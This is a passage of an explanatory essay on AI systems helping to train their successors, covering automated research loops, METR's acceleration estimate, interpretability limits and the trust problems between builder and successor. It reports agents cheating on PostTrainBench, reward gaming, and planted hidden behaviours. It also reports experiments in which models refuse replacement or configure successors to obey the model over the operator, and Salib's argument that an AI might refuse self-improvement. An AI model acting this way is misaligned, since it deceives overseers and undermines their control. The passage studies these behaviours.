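They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, none above 30 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla correction contributes another factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, which multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain.

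The yearly rates therefore depend on which older model is used as the baseline. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, and each increase made the same invention more valuable. Comparing each year's models with an LSTM therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody has invented anything since the year before. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

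The second result assumes that a mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites later work that puts the gain at 7-fold or even 20-fold, and rising with scale. The extrapolation is also very long. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude less than the budgets they are meant to explain. A factor of about 6.5 of the original 22,000 remains unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues think it could come from data, among other things.

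Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Their effects on the scores were mostly independent, so better data helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one. However, the combined saving in compute was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two figures would give.

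Patel and Han doubt that this ratio applies to the largest models. A small network has little capacity and gains a lot from careful data selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study that finds that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which a test with small models can't show.

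The competing explanations are an architecture that makes better use of compute, a corrected ratio of data to network size, and better text. Researchers found and confirmed all three by training networks and comparing results, and the AI systems that now look for recipe changes work the same way. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. An improvement that helps mainly at scale is easy to miss in a small experiment, and a full account of a small network's weights wouldn't necessarily reveal it either.

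### Theory and intuition about training

Researchers have theories about how gradients behave, and good researchers have intuitions that save them many failed runs. So one could object that the progress did rest on understanding.

The placement of normalisation in the transformer is a good test case. Normalisation rescales the numbers in the hidden state to keep them in a workable range. The original transformer did this after each block added its result, which made training delicate. In 2018, two researchers moved the step to before each block. In a study the following year, the new order worked better in most settings, but not for translation with plenty of data. According to Lourie and colleagues, the question was settled only in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that the new order improves the gradients at the start of training.

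This was real understanding, and it saved expensive experiments with deep networks. But the analysis concerned the start of training, when the weights are still random numbers, so it can't have depended on what trained weights compute. It is recipe knowledge that includes the reason the recipe works. Similarly, a person who knows that a gradient describes only small changes can explain why a step of 0.1 overshoots in the six-weight network, and will be wary of large steps in other networks, without knowing what the second middle unit is for. Knowing this about gradients would do little to help an editor choose which of 27 billion weights to change.

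Experiments can partly replace such a theory. Lourie and colleagues returned to the question by training 1,535 models of 4 to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as it takes to train four or five one-billion-parameter models. The new order was easier to tune and performed better across the sizes they tested. However, the old order appears to do better at sizes beyond those tested if each design gets its own estimate of E, and the researchers already knew the answer they were looking for.

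Researchers have also relied on intuitions about what a network needs to compute, such as the idea that it should be able to look back at distant words. These are ideas about language and design, and training may or may not confirm them. Interpretability has inspired some changes to how models are designed and trained, but researchers developed the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reinforcement learning on checkable answers without first explaining trained weights.

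Recipe knowledge is less useful for predicting a new network's abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. When the training data stays the same, models with equal loss have about equal abilities, so a developer can safely choose an architecture by its loss. This no longer holds when the data changes, and Patel and Han found that most of the gain came from data. Developers who change the data have to train and test the model to find out what it can do.

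## AI systems that improve the training of their successors

People used to do all of this training and testing themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of it, in a loop:

1. The AI proposes a change to the training recipe, such as a different step size.
2. It writes the code for the change.
3. It trains a small network with the new recipe.
4. A test program runs the finished network and returns a score.
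5. The AI keeps the change if the score has improved, drops it if not, and goes back to the first step.
6. Changes that survive go into the recipe for the next large run.

The AI does not examine the weights at any step to see what the network has learned to compute. The closest it comes is reading the training log, which often records the overall size of the gradient and so helps the AI judge whether training is stable.

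Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a minimal version of this loop, in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text outside its training data. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. One added a missing multiplier to the attention layers. Karpathy then applied all the helpful changes to a model twice as deep, and the training time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

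Most proposed changes fail, so the loop depends on telling real gains from luck. The same recipe gives a slightly different loss each time, because training starts from different random weights. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the AI keeps any change that lowers the loss by at least 0.01 in a single comparison. Then about 8 in 100 useless changes will pass, while a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.01 will pass only half the time. If the AI averages 16 runs of each version and lowers the threshold to 0.005, only about 1 in 430 useless changes will pass, and nearly all changes that truly lower the loss by 0.01 will. This takes 16 times as much compute, but it lets an AI find out what a change does without being able to predict it.

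### Faster training code

Changes that speed up training without altering its result are the easiest to check. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, looks for such changes. It starts from a piece of code and a program that scores it. Language models write variations, the program scores them, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which to develop further. According to Google Cloud, the scores feed into the next round of proposals.

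In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system had sped up the training of its own successors. The routine became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. If a routine takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

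f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, f is about 0.05, so even an infinitely fast version of this routine would have saved only about 5% of the training time. The actual 1% saving would shorten a 90-day run by less than a day. The saving in engineers' time was larger, because automated experiments took days instead of the weeks experts had needed. Other training code may have more room for improvement. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, had used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast.

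Anthropic asks each of its new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic reported an average speedup of about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so 52× is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic could train a real model. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

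People still design most of these loops. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people set the goal, the constraints, the tests and the rule for accepting a change to code for AI chips. The agents wrote candidate changes, measured how long each part of the code took to run and suggested further experiments. When progress stalled, people intervened, for example by switching between GPT and Claude models.

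### Data and settings

An AI can also write the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which teaches a model to write material for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. Gradient descent then uses these notes to train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model without changing its original weights. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the notes that led to the best scores become examples that train the model to write better notes.

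Before any adaptation, the 7-billion-parameter model used in SEAL answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, while training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning which notes worked, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The model learned to write good training data for itself without anyone explaining how a note changes the weights. But each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the model had to be fine-tuned and tested each time, and learning new passages made it forget earlier ones.

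*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can turn a small pretrained model into a useful one. Each agent gets one chip and ten hours, and decides for itself which data and training methods to use. In the March 2026 results, the best agent's models averaged 23.2% on the target tests, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. On narrow goals, agents could do better than the developers. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a downloaded finished model as their own.

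In *SIA* (2026), an agent decides when to stop improving the program around a model and start training the model. One task was to write fast chip code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. Changes to the surrounding program gave a speedup of 1.14× and then stopped helping, so the agent switched to reinforcement learning. Each attempt i counted in training in proportion to

exp(rᵢ/β)

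where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. With β = 0.5, an attempt with a reward of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The final speedup was 14.02×. The agent chose the method, and gradient descent found the weights that made the model better at programming this chip. Since the training was aimed at a single piece of code, the result doesn't show that the model became a better programmer in general.

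### Why the loop needs an outside signal

In all these cases, the score comes from a clock, a correctness check, or questions with known answers, rather than from the model's own assessment. Training a model only to imitate its own outputs does not improve it.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and its developers train it on a large sample of its own answers. The sample is 70% right and 30% wrong, which is what the model already produces, so the average gradient is zero. More generally, let p be the probabilities the model now assigns to its possible outputs, and q the probabilities after training. The expected loss on the model's own outputs is

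H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the present outputs are, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the unchanged model is the best imitator of its own outputs.

Because each sample is finite, the model's accuracy drifts. If it learns from 100 answers of which 73 are right, it starts the next round at 73%. A different sample could just as easily have lowered its accuracy. After enough rounds, one of the two answers will fail to appear in a sample, and from then on the model will never give it. If training matches each sample exactly, there is a 70% chance that the right answer is the one that remains. Over many such questions the average score is still 70%, but the model now gives only one answer to each question.

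A model that gets 70% of answers right can improve by training only on those of its answers that pass a checker. If the checker passes a fraction r of right answers and a fraction w of wrong ones, the odds of a right answer go from 7 : 3 to 7r : 3w. A checker that passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones raises the model's accuracy to about 96%. One that passes both kinds at the same rate adds nothing, and one that passes wrong answers at a higher rate makes the model worse.

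A model can improve somewhat by training on the majority vote among its own answers. If it answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time, and training on majority answers will push its accuracy towards 100%. But if it is right only 30% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the majority is right only 22% of the time, and training pushes its accuracy towards zero. The process ends when the model always gives the answer that was originally its most common one, so any gain comes only from making the model more consistent.

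Further progress requires information that the model's weights don't already determine. This information can come from running a program to see whether it works, from a proof checker that verifies every step of a proof, or from new data such as human writing, laboratory measurements and users' corrections of the model's mistakes. A weaker model can also learn from a stronger one, as in distillation, but this option isn't available to the strongest model.

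Each of these signals has limits. A test rewards any way of passing it, including training on the test questions, as some agents did. A proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Laboratory measurements take as long as the experiments do. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Signals for research judgment are probably the scarcest, because it can take months to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and the lines that nobody pursued give no results.

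### What Anthropic reported about its own research

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

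Code is hard to convert into research progress. If researchers spend half their time coding and every result takes a fixed amount of code, even instant coding can only double their output of code and results. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that they now write more code per result. Kwa considers two explanations in a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Either coding has sped up at least 23-fold and much of the extra code is worth little, or coding has sped up less and the extra code is worth more. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

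In Anthropic research in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a strong model that reached 70% under weak supervision would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

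Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concluded that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

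### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

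The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on one scale. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. Including models from other developers gives a ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

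METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

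Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. Progress comes from better recipes and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute grows no faster than before, recipes must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better recipes takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9 times, which rises to perhaps 10 if the easiest discoveries were made first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

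Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. In an August report, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The assessment revealed that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

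AI has so far accelerated AI development mainly by helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

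## Whether slow progress in interpretability holds back successor training

AI systems now help improve training recipes without any explanation of the weights, and people have few such explanations to give them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Whether the gap slows successor training depends on how large it is and on which steps of the work need the missing knowledge.

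### Why single units are hard to read

Going through a language model's units and noting what each one responds to often fails to explain the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the company's researchers found some units with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of different words and concepts.

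The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units. It does this by giving each concept a direction in the hidden state instead of a unit of its own. For example, a hidden state of only two numbers can hold three concepts if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the hidden state by the concept's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the hidden state is (1, 0), and the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting the negative sums to zero, as the middle units of the six-weight network do, leaves the right answer. If A and B are both present, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), and the sums for A and B are only 0.5 each. So the scheme works best when few concepts are present at once,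 which is normal in text. It also works much better in a larger hidden state. With 8,000 numbers in the hidden state, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, which leaves room for far more than 8,000 concepts.

This makes the network hard to read, because the first of the two numbers changes with A, B and C. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Units can respond to several unrelated things even in a network that has enough units for all its concepts, and some concepts don't correspond to a single direction.

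### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the hidden states at one place in the language model. It turns each hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state, D(z). The second term penalises every nonzero number in the list, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each hidden state with as few nonzero numbers as it can. In the example, the best list for the hidden state (1, 0) is close to (1, 0, 0), which identifies concept A.

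Each position in the list is a feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that give it the highest values. They can also raise its value artificially and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Amodei said that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. The billion is a guess, but researchers can measure how well the features reconstruct the hidden state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used publicly available autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. On the study's prompts, the autoencoders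 missed 6% of the variance in the hidden states at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The researchers added the missing part back so that the model would still give its original answers, so those answers may depend on something the features don't capture.

Even if the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, it may arrive at that state in a different way from the model, as Barez and colleagues warn, and a feature with a plausible label may have no effect on what the model does next.

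### Tracing circuits and labelling features

Circuit tracing follows features from layer to layer to find the steps that lead to an answer. When somebody asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. Researchers can test this path by changing a feature along it and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

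Researchers can trace circuits by training a more readable substitute for parts of the model that computes nearly the same outputs from sparse features. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of substitute, the cross-layer transcoder, takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They consider this infeasible for the largest models.

Training the substitute takes little compute compared with training the model itself. If a 9-billion-parameter model trains on 8 trillion tokens, the six-operations rule gives about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. A single chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 300,000 hours, and the substitute's 3,000 hours would add only 1%. But the compute for the substitute rises steeply with depth, because the features at each layer feed into all later layers, and doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples these connections.

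Labour may be the more serious limit. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need 57 years without a break. Language models therefore now do much of this work. They suggest what a feature means and then test the suggestion, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes.

Tracing also takes less work than it used to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through a model's ordinary units, without training a substitute. About 100 units were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training reduced the number of connections in a model's attention layers, which cut the time for one trace from several hours to several minutes.

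These are explanations of narrow behaviours, and later work may overturn them. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on a problem from group theory, where two published explanations turned out to be incomplete before a third covered both. The survey also cites a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading hidden states did no better than agents with only the model's transcripts. This result is more worrying than a low feature count, because mechanistic understanding is supposed to make such predictions possible.

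### Whether the gap is widening

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the 9-billion-parameter model in the transcoder example. Barez and colleagues think models' capabilities are growing faster than interpretability tools can scale. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why models with 70 billion parameters or more are harder to explain: their parts can combine in many more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each part may contribute less to any one answer.

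These reasons are mostly arguments, and the last two are conjectures. Interpretability has no widely accepted benchmarks, so researchers have no common scale for measuring the gap from year to year. The answer also depends on whether one counts the features researchers can explain or the ones they can't. If they explain ten times as many features while the largest model comes to contain a hundred times as many, they can explain more features than before but a smaller share of the total.

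The gap may also depend on how people build models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a module of human-understandable concepts to the architecture. All four of its measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew by three orders of magnitude. Small runs also predicted the loss of Steerling, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, to within 0.11. However, the module slightly shifts the exponents in the scaling law, and even a small change for the worse would hurt performance more as models grew. Steerling is also far smaller than Kimi K3. Models that are even easier to understand can do much less. The one in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) represents characters' states and simple story conventions, but it is too small for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

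So the gap has probably widened for the largest conventional models, but no result shows that this has to continue.

### Finding out why a training run went wrong

The lag in interpretability has not stopped successors from improving, because developers can choose between training recipes by comparing their results. METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic in the same month that Barez and colleagues described interpretability as lagging behind.

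Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In one case, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. The fault was in the software that ran the training, so finding it didn't require knowing what the networks had learned.

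The cause is harder to find when the network has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a new model is worse than its predecessor at following long arguments, and their training recipes differ in eight ways. If a single change caused the fault, the developers can find it in three runs by reverting half of the remaining candidates each time. If a combination of changes caused it, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible recipes to consider. Testing them is manageable if the fault appears in small models, but very expensive if it appears only in large ones. Knowing which part of the network fails could point to the cause and save some of these runs. In such cases, the lag in interpretability can slow progress in capability, because each wrong guess takes time and computing power.

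Reward gaming causes a different problem, because it makes the score misleading. A model that has learned to satisfy an automatic check without doing the task looks like an improvement, so the loop keeps the recipe that produced it. In an Anthropic exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This doesn't show that the tools were necessary, and the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Developers have less need for interpretability when the gaming is visible in what the model does, because they can also read transcripts, write new tests and improve the check.

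### Why an AI might refuse to build a successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might avoid improving itself because a successor's goals are difficult to check.

Salib starts from the standard argument for worrying about AI that is more capable than people. A very capable system could have almost any goal. Most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and nobody knows how to make sure it has the goal its builders intended. Salib points out that the same argument applies to an AI considering whether to build a more capable one. The paper often refers to what an AI would "fear", but only as shorthand for how it would act.

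An AI can easily copy its objective to its successor, because the objective is readable code, but a network trained on that objective can learn to pursue something that merely went along with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

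Salib then imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal into their shape. Its successor, trained on the same objective, discovers that casting the clips is faster. The successor does better on the objective, but the first AI wanted metal to be bent. To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would need interpretability to find that goal among billions of weights. Making an exact copy may not help either, because if the AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, the copy would compete with it.

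According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and giving a successor the goals it wants. If the third comes before the other two, the AI has no reason to pause. Salib thinks AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to control a successor's goals, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of goals. An AI that recognised the risk but could not yet control a successor's goals would wait, so Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, at least if AIs had any influence over it.

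AI progress hasn't levelled off so far. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the risk of self-improvement, and Claude now helps to build its successors. This is limited evidence against Salib's argument, because the argument excludes AI that people use as a tool and people still decide what Anthropic trains. But it does weaken the inference that an AI that recognises the risk will refuse the work.

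There are other reasons to doubt that an AI would hold back:

- **Some improvements hardly affect goals.** Code that trains the same network faster doesn't change what the network learns. Salib accepts that an AI could improve its own hardware at relatively low risk, but thinks that a very large increase in speed might still change its priorities.
- **Refusing may be worse.** Suppose an AI expects people to replace it with a model that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals. If a successor of its own would have a 40% chance, it does better to build one, even though it will probably fail.
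- **An AI may be indifferent to the risk.** It may not try to preserve its goals at all. If some AIs refuse and others don't, the next generation will come from those that don't.

Unlike Salib, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* from If Anyone Builds It argues that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. People could also build the next model without an AI's cooperation. Salib suggests that AIs might work together to prevent this, perhaps after inspecting each other's code to establish trust, but notes that such inspection could itself be a hard interpretability problem.

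### Trusting a successor that is smarter than its builder

Even an AI that could read its successor's weights couldn't predict everything the successor would do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. This is the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses that phrase for the more abstract reasoning that a builder has to rely on instead. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning.

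They knew this because they had designed the search. Nobody designs the corresponding computation in a language model, so researchers have to infer what the model is trying to do from tests or interpretability. This requires explaining how the network chooses its actions, but not predicting every action.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied the problem in formal logic. A builder would like to reason that its successor thinks much as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too. MIRI called the difficulty with this the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the builder wants to allow every action that its successor proves to be safe, and both use the same axioms. For each action, the builder has to prove the following:

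If there is a proof that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Suppose an AI builds a successor that uses the same axioms, and wants to prove for every action that if those axioms prove the action is safe, then it is safe. According to Löb's theorem, any set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic that proves this about an action also proves that the action is safe. The builder could then prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, so its proofs would be worthless. It can avoid this by giving the successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

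Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), doubted that real AI systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. More recently, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should attach proofs to their modifications, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that a program never deletes a certain file. But nobody knows how to write "has the same aims as its builder" as a precise statement about billions of weights.

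A builder can test the successor's behaviour. If it passes n independent tests without misbehaving, the builder can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a system that does a million tasks a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the successor doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues describe models in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour that standard tests missed but that researchers could detect in the models' hidden states.

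A builder can also make small changes and compare each version with the last. This makes a sudden change in aims less likely, but the risks from each step add up. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of changing the successor's aims without anyone noticing, the chance that this happens at least once is about 18%.

### How models configure their successors

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open-weight models to answer questions about what "I" refers to, then asked them what they would do with a successor. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The training examples contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

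In one scenario, the model has built a much more capable successor under a human operator's instruction and will retire once the successor is in use. It must choose whether to train the successor as its own continuation, to make the successor obey the model before the operator, or to make it follow the operator. These are the average shares of each choice, in percent:

| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the model | Follows the operator |
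|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

A model that identifies with its family, goal or preferences can regard a successor as another instance of itself, because the successor may share them. A new network can't have the old one's weights or be the same running process. When the models could also adjust the successor's training data, they increased the share that taught their own idea of "I" in 67% to 88% of answers.

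Hao and Ho tested whether the models would spread only this idea. In another scenario, a model could, for example, keep or replace its goal, and separately decide whether to train the successor to identify with whichever goal it received. The family, goal and preference versions passed on their own family, goal or preferences in at least 94% of answers and hardly ever chose to teach the idea alone. But the untrained models also kept their own preferences in 98% of answers, so the added training did not create the tendency to keep preferences. Their willingness to hand the successor to the operator in the first scenario may have depended on having that option.

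The experiment can't test Salib's prediction directly, because none of the successor scenarios let the model refuse to build a successor. A separate scenario comes closer, in which a maintainer proposed replacing the model's weights and deleting every copy. The versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models, but the replacement was no better at its tasks, so they weren't refusing an improvement. The models only gave multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, and none configured a real successor. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, with a low-rank adapter. The results show how easily training can change a model's stated preferences about its successor, but not what the model would do during real training.

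### When the missing knowledge causes delay

Uncertainty about a successor's aims slows development only if someone is unwilling to continue without resolving it. Salib imagined that the AI would be unwilling, but the developer could be too. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that interpretability would very likely become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but that extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He proposed that if democratic countries had a one- or two-year lead, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building such systems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

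Barez and colleagues also want developers to invest in interpretability, but they don't think developers should generally have to understand a model completely before releasing it. Waiting would delay useful applications and give researchers less feedback from real use. They prefer clear safety thresholds and several independent safeguards, with stricter requirements where the stakes are high.

A developer that skips checking its successor model's aims loses no time, and the successor may score just as well as one that was checked. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether faults in models' aims are compounding from one generation to the next.

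## Merging, editing and pruning weights by fixed methods

Researchers already change weights directly with fixed formulas that involve little or no training. They average networks, add one network's weight changes to another, overwrite single facts and delete weights. These methods show how much direct editing can achieve with very little mechanistic understanding.

### Averaging networks

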